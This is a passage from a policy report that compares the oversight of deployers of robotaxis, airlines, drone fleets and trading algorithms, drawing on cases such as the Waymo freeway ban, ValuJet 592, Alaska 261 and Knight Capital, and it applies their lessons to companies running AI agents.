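Remote staff need a valid driving licence, but the DMV has confirmed that a foreign one is enough, so Waymo can keep its assistants in the Philippines. This requirement is much easier to meet than the engineering qualification that Germany requires of a technical supervisor. California's choice seems reasonable for staff who mostly confirm that a junction is clear, since knowing how to drive is more relevant to that task than knowing engineering.

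Limits on working hours are inconsistent. Remote drivers of heavy lorries, like ordinary lorry drivers, may drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of robotaxis have no such limit. A taxi driver in California must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving, and a remote robotaxi driver can get just as tired.

The rules limit response times, but neither the DMV's announcement nor the Assembly's paper mentions a supervision ratio. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to run a telephone line for emergency officials whenever their cars are on public roads, and to answer within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. Responders beside a car must also be able to reach remote staff through a voice link within 30 seconds.

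The 30-second limit would have dealt with the 53-minute hold, but it would have done much less about the stopped cars, because it applies to calls from officials and not to requests from vehicles. During the power cut, a handful of people could have promptly answered all 31 calls while more than a thousand stops went on as before. A 30-second answer is useful if the person who answers can then get the car moved, which depends on how many other cars are waiting.

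Local emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its cars, for example around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The DMV's deadline applies to giving that instruction, though some news reports say the cars must clear the area within two minutes. A car blocked by a fallen tree may take much longer to leave, or may be unable to.

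### What companies now have to report

Under the 2018 rules, companies had to report crashes to the DMV only for cars run under a testing permit. Waymo didn't have to report crashes involving its commercial cars to the DMV, but it did so anyway, and federal rules separately required crash reports. Voluntary reports can be incomplete. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, examined Waymo's reports from 2024 and 2025 and found one about a car hitting a raccoon and another about a car running over a vacuum cleaner, but none about a car killing a neighbourhood cat called KitKat.

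Companies must now report crashes under every type of permit, in the format that the federal government uses, and must continue even if the federal requirement ends. They must also report the miles they drive, which lets officials calculate crash rates. For test vehicles, they must report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Hard braking means losing at least 3 metres per second of speed, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. These reports are a sensible early warning, because 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions, and a car that brakes unnecessarily is more likely to be hit from behind.

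The new report most relevant to remote staff covers "immobilisations", or stranded cars. Until 2026 the DMV learned of these from social media and the news. A company must now state how long each car was stuck, what staff did to move it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of its cars were stuck at the same time. The last item would help officials find correlated faults.

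However, a stop counts as an immobilisation only if the car cannot continue and a person has to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. A car that waits 20 minutes for an assistant to confirm that it may proceed, then drives off by itself, does not count. Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips after the power cut, so many of the 1,593 stops might never appear in the new reports. Requiring companies to report how long cars wait for remote assistance would close this gap, and the companies must already have the data.

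According to the law firm Covington, some companies also objected that the "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a company must submit for a permit, was broader than industry standards require. They worried about confidentiality too, since the DMV may ask outside experts to review it. Covington's lawyers add that the reporting duties overlap with federal ones, and that federal law may override some design requirements, including the two-way voice link. If a court agreed, California would lose part of its 30-second rule. ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026), reported that Waymo was reviewing the rules and appreciated the chance to help shape them.

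### Notices without fines

Since July, a California police officer who sees a driverless car run a red light has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, because there is no driver to ticket. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. The officer usually leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours. The deadline is 24 hours if the officer believes the car put someone at risk of injury and marks the notice for priority review.

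The DMV can then ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering. A company that fails to forward a notice on time risks having its permit restricted or losing it.

The California State Assembly paper points out that the police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the DMV may have no way of noticing when a company withholds one. After Cruise, it is odd to rely on the company alone to report bad news about itself. Having the police send a copy directly would cost almost nothing. A human driver who collects enough tickets loses their licence, but the paper notes that these notices carry no set penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV will do when it receives one.

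There seems to be no public count of the notices issued since July, so nobody outside the DMV and the companies can tell whether officers use them much or whether they change anything. Better figures exist for parking tickets, which, unlike the notices, carry fines. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) cites data showing that Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026. The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo's fleet was growing quickly, so the rise does not prove that its parking got worse. But it does suggest that small fines have little effect on a company of this size, and that adding a fine the size of an ordinary traffic ticket to each notice might not achieve much.

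The legislature has since set a larger penalty for robotaxis that obstruct emergency responders. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that local authorities will be able to impose penalties of up to $10,000 when an obstruction lasts more than 30 minutes. The law also requires companies to provide stronger operator support from 2028. Shorter obstructions can still do harm at a house fire, and preventing them will depend mainly on the 30-second and two-minute rules.

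### Waymo's ban from the freeways

The April rules also gave the DMV the milder powers it had lacked with Cruise. It can now reduce a company's fleet, limit where, when and in what weather its cars run, lower their speed, or require a person on board. It used one of these powers against Waymo in November 2026.

In *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, Curry (2026) reports 13 incidents involving freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May. Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled nearly 4,000 of them for a software update. It later returned to freeways, starting in Phoenix.

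In November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman who called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said they had continued after earlier restrictions and corrective action. His explanation did not mention the new notices of noncompliance, and a video of the patrol-car incident had circulated widely, so the notices may have played no part in the decision.

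Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101 and no car had hit anything (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also suspended freeway trips in its other markets, where California's order did not apply.

The contrast with Cruise is encouraging, because a regulator is more likely to act early when it does not have to shut a company down to do so. In 2023 the DMV had to choose between negotiating with Cruise and closing its service, and it suspended the permits only after a woman had been badly injured. In 2026 it was able to take Waymo's cars off the roads where they were most dangerous to construction workers, before any reported injury, while Waymo continued to carry passengers on city streets.

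The case also shows why a duty to update software should include checking how the system performs afterwards. Waymo had identified a fault and changed its software, but its cars still drove into a closed road five months after the recall. The cars may have made a different mistake in November than in the spring, but the workers behind the cones were in the same danger.

Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return to the freeways. It plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The DMV has not said publicly how much evidence it wants, but showing that an error is rare takes a lot of evidence. For example, Waymo's cars would have to meet about 3,000 closures in a row without entering one for the company to be 95% confident that they enter fewer than one in 1,000.

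## Airline operating certificates and the proposed US rule for drone fleets

Airlines buy their aircraft from manufacturers, unlike the companies California's DMV deals with, which both write the driving software and run the cars. Aviation regulators therefore approve the design and the airline separately. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a type certificate to a manufacturer that has shown its design is safe. An airline then needs its own operating certificate before it can carry paying passengers. The airline is the deployer, which the FAA calls a certificate holder or operator.

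Aviation offers far more evidence than robotaxis do on how deployers fail to meet their duties, because investigators have spent decades finding out why certified airlines' planes crash. However, airliners have pilots and are much less autonomous than robotaxis.

The FAA's *Part 119* requires no operating certificate for some commercial flying, such as balloon sightseeing and patrols of power lines and pipelines. The FAA (1995) proposed Part 119 partly because of the accident rate of small commuter airlines.

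### What an airline has to keep up

A large US airline must have a director of safety, a director of operations, a director of maintenance, a chief pilot and a chief inspector. It must tell the FAA within ten days when someone new takes one of these posts or a post becomes vacant. An FAA inspector who finds a problem therefore knows who is responsible for it.

The airline also needs an approved maintenance programme, which lists each task and how often mechanics must do it. The airline can pay another company to do the work but remains responsible for it. A second person must inspect and sign for the most critical tasks.

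The airline must follow its maintenance programme, but because the programme may be wrong, it must also continually analyse whether its maintenance works and correct it if it doesn't. For instance, if a certain pump keeps failing before its scheduled replacement, the airline has to find out whether the interval is too long or the repairs are poor. This duty also covers work done by contractors.

When a fault affects every aircraft of a type, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a legal order to inspect, repair or modify the aircraft by a deadline. An airline can propose another way to reach the same level of safety, but the FAA has to approve it. Airlines can often get permission to fly a faulty aircraft to a repair base, but one FAA directive, which follows an earlier European one, prohibits these flights.

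Aircraft may fly with minor faults if these appear on an approved minimum equipment list. The list has to anticipate emergencies. In 1996, ValuJet flight 592 left Miami with a broken interphone, the telephone between cabin and cockpit. ValuJet's list allowed this if the crew had an alternative procedure and the public-address system worked. When fire broke out, a flight attendant had to open the cockpit door to warn the pilots, which probably let in some smoke. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, asked the FAA in its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to require a working interphone before departure.

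Pilots on passenger flights must have at least ten hours' rest before going on duty, and a crew of two may fly for only eight or nine hours, depending on when they start. The limits for mechanics were much looser. In 1997 the NTSB pointed out that a mechanic could legally work 26 days in a row and take the month's days off at the end.

Airlines also employ dispatchers, who plan flights and follow them from the ground. They are the nearest equivalent to a robotaxi company's remote assistants. The FAA's *Prohibition of Remote Dispatching* (2026) would stop dispatchers from working outside designated centres except in an emergency that disables a centre. California, by contrast, lets Waymo's assistants work from the Philippines.

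Large airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound. How long a recorder keeps its data can matter as much as what it records. When an Alaska Airlines jet crashed in 2000, its voice recorder held only the last 30 minutes, so investigators could not hear the pilots' first attempts to deal with the fault. The NTSB had already recommended that voice recorders keep two hours of sound.

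Since 2018, US airlines have also needed a safety management system, a documented routine for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the measures work. An airline planning flights to a mountain airport might identify sudden winds as a hazard, train its pilots for them, and later examine flight data to see whether their landings are stable. The routine lets airlines deal with hazards that no rule mentions yet, which partly addresses the European expert group's worry about fixed lists of precautions.

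### How the FAA checks

The FAA assigns each airline principal inspectors, who can examine its aircraft, premises and records. It also encourages airlines to report their own violations. If the violation was not deliberate and the airline reports it promptly and corrects it, the FAA normally imposes no fine. Pilots and mechanics have similar protection when they report their own mistakes. Regulators give up some penalties to learn about events they might never find by inspection, such as a pilot's near miss on an empty taxiway.

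The arrangement depends on the FAA having stronger powers in reserve. It can limit, suspend or revoke a certificate, and in an emergency it can do so immediately. An airline that hides a violation risks a much larger loss than the fine it avoided.

### ValuJet 592 and its maintenance contractor

On 11 May 1996, ValuJet flight 592 crashed in the Everglades about ten minutes after take-off, killing all 110 people on board. A fire had started in the cargo hold, which contained five boxes of chemical oxygen generators. These supply passengers' emergency masks and become very hot when they operate. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had removed them from three other ValuJet aircraft because they were near or past their expiry dates.

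ValuJet's policy was not to carry hazardous materials, but neither company had explained this to SabreTech's staff in Miami. ValuJet's operations manuals banned hazardous cargo, but a recent addition to its maintenance manual, which the FAA had never approved, explained how to pack some hazardous aircraft parts. The ValuJet dispatcher on duty that day thought the airline was allowed to carry them.

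SabreTech's mechanics had not put safety caps on the generators. The NTSB concluded that the caps would very probably have prevented the accident. The work card for removing the generators did not require an inspector to sign for each task, so perhaps nobody checked the work.

The investigators named three probable causes:

- SabreTech failed to prepare, package and identify the generators properly.
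- ValuJet failed to oversee its contracted maintenance.
- The FAA failed to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold.

The NTSB recommended detectors and extinguishers after a cargo fire in 1988, but the FAA rejected them in 1993 as not worth their cost.

The FAA had already noticed that ValuJet was in trouble. Its Atlanta office stepped up inspections and in February 1996 stopped the airline from growing, and a headquarters report recommended considering immediate recertification. But these inspections covered only ValuJet's own work, not that of its heavy-maintenance contractors. The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for ValuJet never completed an inspection of SabreTech. He once arrived to join one but left after about three hours for other business.

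A different inspector was responsible for SabreTech itself, along with 30 other certificate holders. The manager in Atlanta had asked for more inspectors, but the FAA's regional office refused because its staffing model showed that Atlanta had too many. The model had not kept up with ValuJet's rapid growth.

After the crash, inspectors found enough problems at SabreTech's Miami site that it surrendered its certificate. ValuJet stopped flying for about three months. Jim Hall, the NTSB's chairman, blamed "failure up and down the line", as Lopez reported for FlightGlobal.

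Before the accident, the rules already made ValuJet responsible for SabreTech's work, but this duty had little effect because the airline checked its contractor too little and the FAA did not notice. Stopping ValuJet's growth was a sensible mild penalty, like the DMV's fleet limits, but it could not correct a fault at a site that the FAA had not properly inspected.

### Alaska Airlines 261 and the stretched intervals

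On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The MD-83 adjusted the angle of its horizontal tail with a jackscrew, a long threaded rod that turns inside a nut. The nut's threads wear down with use, so mechanics have to grease the assembly and periodically measure how loose it has become. On flight 261, the threads sheared off and the pilots lost control.

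The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003) attributes the wear to insufficient greasing. Longer intervals, which the FAA had approved or accepted, contributed.

| Task | Alaska's interval in the 1980s | Alaska's interval from 1996 | Manufacturer's interval in the late 1990s | FAA's order after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greasing the jackscrew | 500 flight hours | 8 months, about 2,550 hours | 3,600 hours | 650 hours |
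| Measuring the wear | 5,000 flight hours | 30 months, about 9,550 hours | 7,000 or 7,200 hours | 2,000 hours |

Alaska lengthened the greasing interval four times, in 1988, 1991, 1994 and 1996. Investigators could not establish what justification, if any, it gave for the first three changes. For the fourth, it showed the FAA the manufacturer's new recommended interval, which was longer than Alaska's own. The people who wrote that recommendation had not consulted the manufacturer's design engineers. The original 1964 specification for this family of aircraft called for greasing every 300 to 350 hours. An airline could therefore follow the manufacturer's current advice and still grease the part far too rarely.

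Alaska Airlines measured jackscrew wear at every second major inspection. In 1996 it used the maintenance histories of five aircraft to justify extending the time between major inspections from 13 to 15 months. Nobody separately considered how this would affect the jackscrew. The time between wear measurements grew by only 15%, from 26 to 30 months, but the flight hours between them grew by about 50% because Alaska was also flying its aircraft more each month.

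Alaska was the only US airline that set calendar limits for these two tasks without also limiting flight hours. Germany's 90-day inspection of driverless vehicles has a similar weakness, because a robotaxi that drives 20 hours a day wears out much faster than a shuttle that runs for four. A limit on both days and kilometres, whichever comes first, would solve this.

Mechanics last measured the accident aircraft's jackscrew in September 1997. One reading was right at the limit and another was below it, so the aircraft went back into service. The next measurement was due in March 2000, but the aircraft crashed two months earlier, nearly 9,000 flight hours after the last measurement. If Alaska Airlines had kept to the manufacturer's interval, mechanics would have measured the jackscrew again at least 1,800 flight hours before the crash and might have found the wear.

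Over the same period, the 1987 interval would have required 17 greasings, and the 1996 interval required three. An aircraft can probably survive a mechanic missing one greasing out of 17, but when there are only three, a single bad job leaves the part dry for thousands of hours. The job was also easy to do badly because the access panel was so small that a mechanic's hand blocked the view. One person did the work and signed for it. The NTSB wanted a larger panel and a second signature.

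*McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, the FAA's lessons from the accident, notes that dry residue had plugged the grease passage and describes changing maintenance intervals as normal industry practice. Airlines have good reasons to change intervals, since unnecessary maintenance costs money and can introduce mistakes. The NTSB objected that Alaska Airlines and the FAA had treated a lack of recorded trouble with the jackscrew as evidence that it needed less attention. The board wanted airlines to justify each change to a critical task with technical data.

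Aircraft designers already have a rule of thumb for setting inspection intervals. If a crack would take 6,000 hours to become dangerous, the airline should inspect at least every 3,000 hours, so that it has a second chance to find the crack. But this depends on knowing how fast the damage grows. On one Hawaiian Airlines DC-9, grit in the grease made the nut wear about 15 times faster than expected, so the NTSB doubted that even the new 2,000-hour interval was safe.

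### Better maintenance or a better design

The investigators criticised both the maintenance and the design, but they put maintenance first. In a statement in the NTSB report, Board member John Goglia called the crash "a maintenance accident", and the other three members joined his statement. He said that one major airline that maintained its jackscrews diligently had never seen one wear seriously. This is strong evidence for certifying airlines as well as aircraft, because one deployer had used the same approved design safely before it failed fatally with another.

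The board also criticised the MD-83 for having no backup if the threads failed. It concluded that nobody should rely on maintenance alone where a single failure could be catastrophic and a feasible design could remove the danger. Goglia accepted that a better design would help, but feared that airlines would then take less care.

Both arguments apply to the division of duties between providers and deployers. If a provider has 1,000 deployers and 99% of them do a critical task properly, ten still don't. If the provider can remove the need for the task, it protects the customers of all ten. Where it can't, the customers' protection depends on deployers doing the task properly, and someone has to check that they do.

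The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) quotes the NTSB's finding that the FAA's surveillance of Alaska Airlines "had been deficient for at least several years". A follow-up inspection in September 2000 found that Alaska had not fully corrected the problems inspectors listed in April. The board considered asking for another inspection by a team from FAA headquarters but dropped the idea. One member objected, arguing that no independent team had yet confirmed the repairs to Alaska's maintenance system.

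### Airlines that pass the industry's own audit

ValuJet and Alaska both held certificates, which raises the question of how much certification and inspection reduce accidents. Comparing US airlines cannot answer it, because they all need a certificate. The closest available comparison is between airlines that have and have not passed an additional audit by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, which keeps a register of those that pass. In IATA's annual figures, airlines outside the register have typically had about twice as many accidents per flight as those on it, and in some years more.

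The audit probably explains only part of the lower accident rate among registered airlines. IATA requires its members to pass, so the register contains most of the large international airlines, which tend to have newer aircraft, use better-equipped airports and answer to stronger regulators. A badly run airline may fail the audit or never apply. If large airlines had one accident per million flights and small ones had two, and only the large ones joined the register, IATA would find a twofold difference even if the audit had no effect on safety.

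Comparing each airline's record before and after it joined would be fairer, but accidents are too rare to do this for a single airline. At one accident per million flights, an airline that makes 100,000 flights a year has an accident about once a decade. Researchers would have to pool many airlines and allow for the general improvement in aviation safety over the same years. Who pays the auditor also matters.

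### Part 108 and companies that fly drones

In August 2025, the FAA proposed certifying deployers of drones that fly beyond the sight of anyone on the ground (FAA, 2025). Companies now need individual waivers and exemptions for such flights. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that the proposed rule, Part 108, would replace these with one set of requirements for deliveries, farming, inspections and similar work, but not for carrying people.

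According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load and would fly no higher than 400 feet. Every company would need approval for its area, as in Germany. The type of authorisation would depend on risk:

| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| For | Smaller fleets, lighter drones and limited operations | Larger fleets, or heavier or faster drones |
| FAA review | Quick | Thorough, with closer oversight afterwards |
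| Safety management system and training programme | Not among the listed requirements | Required |

The larger change is that responsibility would move from pilots to companies. Today the FAA licenses a remote pilot, who is responsible for the flight. Under Part 108, the company would be responsible for having qualified people. *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* (Commercial UAV News) calls this shift the proposal's most important implication. An operations supervisor would be responsible for safety and compliance and, as Autonomy Global (2025) notes, for adequate staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the drones and intervene where necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's licence.

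Holding the company responsible, rather than licensing each coordinator, makes sense for a fleet that mostly flies itself. If 50 drones make the same navigation error, the cause is more likely to be the company's software or planning than any one coordinator. But a licensed pilot has a personal reason to refuse an unsafe flight, because they could lose their licence. A coordinator without a licence may find it harder to refuse, which makes the supervisor's independence more important.

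The FAA sets no general ratio of drones to supervisors in its summary. It would judge proposals to fly several drones at once case by case so, as in Germany, companies would have no fixed number to plan by.

The reporting duties are broader than California's. Companies would report total flight hours for each drone, unplanned landings, lost control or communication, malfunctions that take a drone into a forbidden area, security breaches, and any flight that does more than $500 of damage. An unplanned landing, the drone equivalent of a stranded robotaxi, would count even if the drone later took off again without help. Companies would also keep records of every flight, including who was on duty, and of mechanical problems, maintenance and training.

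The FAA would do less checking of the drones themselves. Manufacturers would test them against standards agreed by the industry, and the drones would not need the usual airworthiness certificates. Safety would therefore depend heavily on how companies maintain them. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Final Rule Opens New Inspection Options for Single-Engine Turbines*, reports that from 11 January 2027 a separate rule will let drones use inspection programmes written by their manufacturer or owner. After Alaska 261, the FAA should ask for the evidence behind the inspection intervals in those programmes.

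Part 108 is not yet law, and the final version may differ from the proposal. The proposal attracted more than a million comments, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened the consultation on how drones and crewed aircraft should avoid each other. Some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. The White House has been reviewing the final rule since 10 July. The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline for publication, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

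### What would work for software agents

Like ValuJet, a retailer that runs a refund agent relies on outside companies whose work it cannot easily see. Making the retailer responsible for that work would give it a reason to test each new version of the model and ask its provider what has changed. Naming a manager who is accountable for the agent would cost very little.

A company deploying software could just as easily make Alaska's mistake with intervals. After six months without reported problems, the retailer might have its clerks review one refund in 20 instead of every one. But the lack of reports may mean either that the agent makes few errors or that nobody has noticed them. Before cutting the reviews, the retailer could insert some deliberately wrong refunds and see how many the clerks catch at the lower rate. It should also tie the number of reviews to the number of refunds rather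 than to the calendar.

A minimum equipment list would also be useful. The retailer could use it to decide in advance that the agent may answer questions but not pay anyone if the log stops recording, and that large refunds must wait if no clerk is on duty. Without a written list, staff must decide during a fault, when customers are complaining and the easiest choice is to leave everything running.

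Airworthiness directives would transfer less well. The FAA can usually find out which aircraft contain a faulty part, and many parts wear slowly enough for airlines to act before they fail. A provider can replace a model overnight, and a bad software rollout can do its damage within an hour, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. But a provider that hosts its model can correct it for every customer at once, while an aircraft manufacturer has to wait for each airline to make the repair. Directives for agents would therefore be most useful for things that deployers control, such as a permission that every deployer should withdraw from its agents.

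Scheduled inspections also work best when damage builds up gradually. If customers slowly persuade a refund agent to be more lenient, its approval rate may rise, which a weekly check could detect. A new model can behave differently as soon as it is in use, so the retailer needs to test whenever the model changes rather than on a fixed date.

The number of deployers is the hardest problem. An FAA inspector responsible for 31 certificate holders could not oversee SabreTech properly. Even at that ratio, a regulator would need nearly 1,000 inspectors for 30,000 companies with AI agents. Part 108's division by risk is a more realistic model than the airline certificate. A shop whose agent can refund at most $50 might need no approval, while a bank whose agent moves customers' savings could need a certificate, a safety management system and regular inspections.

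## Knight Capital and the rules for firms that run trading algorithms

Trading algorithms can do serious damage in minutes, too fast for scheduled inspections to catch, so the rules for firms that run them rely heavily on limits that software enforces automatically. A trading algorithm is a program that decides some part of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or size. Deployers, called brokers or dealers in US rules and investment firms in EU rules, have had detailed continuing duties since 2011 in the United States and 2018 in the EU.

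Most trading algorithms are far simpler than an AI agent, but they act on their own and faster than anyone can follow. Regulators have also published unusually detailed accounts of what went wrong at two of the firms that ran them.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, partly for customers and partly for itself. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software update nearly destroyed the firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, brought a case against Knight, which was settled by the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

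Knight's router split large orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. The router had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted shares to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was full.

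In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, so Knight meant to delete that function. Its staff installed the update in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

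At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Reading them would have given staff up to an hour and a half to find the eighth server before the market opened.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept trading on customer orders that had already been filled. The 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 each. Senior staff saw a large position building in one of Knight's accounts at the open, but that account collected trades from several sources, and they could not quickly tell where the trades came from.

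The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then it held $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion, which it would have to buy back. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, which brought it close to bankruptcy. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

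### The US rule that Knight was already under

Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, had applied to Knight for a year. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced it for brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through that access. Their systems must block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit, or if it looks like a mistake or a duplicate. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these financial controls, so it cannot rely on customers to check their own orders. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

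Knight fell short on almost every part of the rule.

| What the rule requires | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Automatic blocking of orders beyond a preset capital limit | A $2 million limit on the account in question, which no software enforced, and a monitoring screen that did not display limits |
| Automatic blocking of erroneous or duplicate orders | Checks on orders before they entered the router, but no adequate check on what came out |
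| Controls and procedures that manage the risks of trading | No second check of the router's updates, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
| A written description of the controls | A document that omitted an important trading desk until July 2012 |
| Regular reviews of whether the controls are effective | Reviews that never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned |
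| A chief executive's certificate that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Knight's failed reviews explain much of the rest. Staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but this could not reveal missing controls. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether other systems could also send bad orders.

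The wording of the certificate was a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice. He believed he was certifying full compliance, and he had a report in which eight senior employees had signed similar statements with a similar error. Correct wording would therefore have changed nothing on 1 August. Certification gives a chief executive a personal reason to ask hard questions, but it adds little when everyone signs on the basis of the same incomplete review. Outsiders also have reason to treat such attestations with care.

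Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the error had already cost. Knight bore most of the cost of its mistake, much as a strictly liable deployer would, but this did not make it careful because it had not understood the risk. That is a good argument for requiring specific controls even where a deployer would bear large losses itself.

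The market access rule is still in force. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing a separate rule about trading at the best available price. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) lists only conforming amendments to the market access rule, so its limits and certification should stay in place.

### What an automatic limit would have saved

Knight's unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second on average. It eventually lost about 7% of their value. If both rates had been constant, which is a simplification, different safeguards would have had roughly these results:

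| Safeguard | Unwanted position when trading stops | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop at $2 million | $2 million, in under a second | $0.1 million |
| Automatic stop at $100 million | $100 million, after 41 seconds | $7 million |
| Alert after 5 seconds, then 10 minutes for staff to find the cause and stop trading | $1.5 billion | $100 million |
| What Knight had | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

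Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault in ten minutes would be quick, yet it would cost about 15 times as much as a fairly generous automatic limit. Training staff to stop first and diagnose later would reduce the difference. But Knight's staff would have had to disconnect a system that was also handling genuine customer orders, and people hesitate to do that when they are unsure. A fixed limit in software avoids this delay because somebody has made the decision in advance. Knight knew how to build such a stop, since one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies that lost too much money.

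Where a firm places a limit matters as well as the limit's size. Knight checked orders before they entered its router, but the fault was inside the router. A simple comparison of the orders going in with the orders coming out would have revealed a serious problem.

### The EU standard

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) is more specific than the American rule and remains the standard. A non-binding guide from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), explains how national regulators should apply it.

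Firms must automatically block orders whose price, value or volume is out of range and cap the number of messages they send to an exchange. They also need a throttle that, after a set number of repeated executions, disables a strategy until a designated person switches it back on. Such a throttle on Knight's router could have ended the episode almost at once. ESMA also expects firms to add up the small orders that come from one large order and compare the total with the original, to catch loops like Power Peg's.

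A person designated by senior management must review any material change before it goes live. The firm must record who made the change, who approved it and when. A reviewer who read only the code might still have missed the server Knight failed to update, so the review needs to include what is running on each machine.

While the firm is trading, the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk controller who does not report to that trader must both monitor the algorithm in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds. The regulation requires enough staff with the right skills, though it sets no supervision ratio. Risk and compliance staff must have the authority to challenge the traders.

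The stop function must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. Cancelling orders can't undo completed trades, so at Knight it would have achieved little unless somebody also shut down the router. Firms must therefore plan separately for shutting down an algorithm, and must be able to do it without disrupting the market. An abrupt stop may, for example, leave a firm with a large accidental bet if it has bought one set of shares but not yet sold another to balance it.

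Every year, the firm's risk managers must assess all of this and write a validation report. If the firm has internal auditors, they check the report. Senior management approves it, and the firm must correct any deficiencies found. The firm must also test its systems at twice the highest volume of messages and trades in the previous six months. A robotaxi company could test its remote-assistance desk in the same way, though twice the recent peak would be too low to simulate a citywide power cut.

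The regulation places these duties on the firm even when it buys the algorithm from someone else. ESMA says the contract should let the firm suspend the algorithm without the provider's consent, which would be a sensible term for any company that rents an AI agent.

Two other points in the guide are useful beyond trading. A firm can't escape the rules by having a trader approve each order, because the algorithm still sets the order's price, timing or size. Firms should also watch for adjustments that each seem too minor to test but together change how a model behaves.

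### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Britain has kept its own version of the EU standard, and its two financial regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the sequence of events.

At 8:54 the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700. The trader then checked one field that should have shown the order's true value. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one and displayed minus 58 million, which looked right.

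At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. The trader overrode all the "soft" ones with one click, without scrolling down. The other 65 warnings came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). These blocks removed $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

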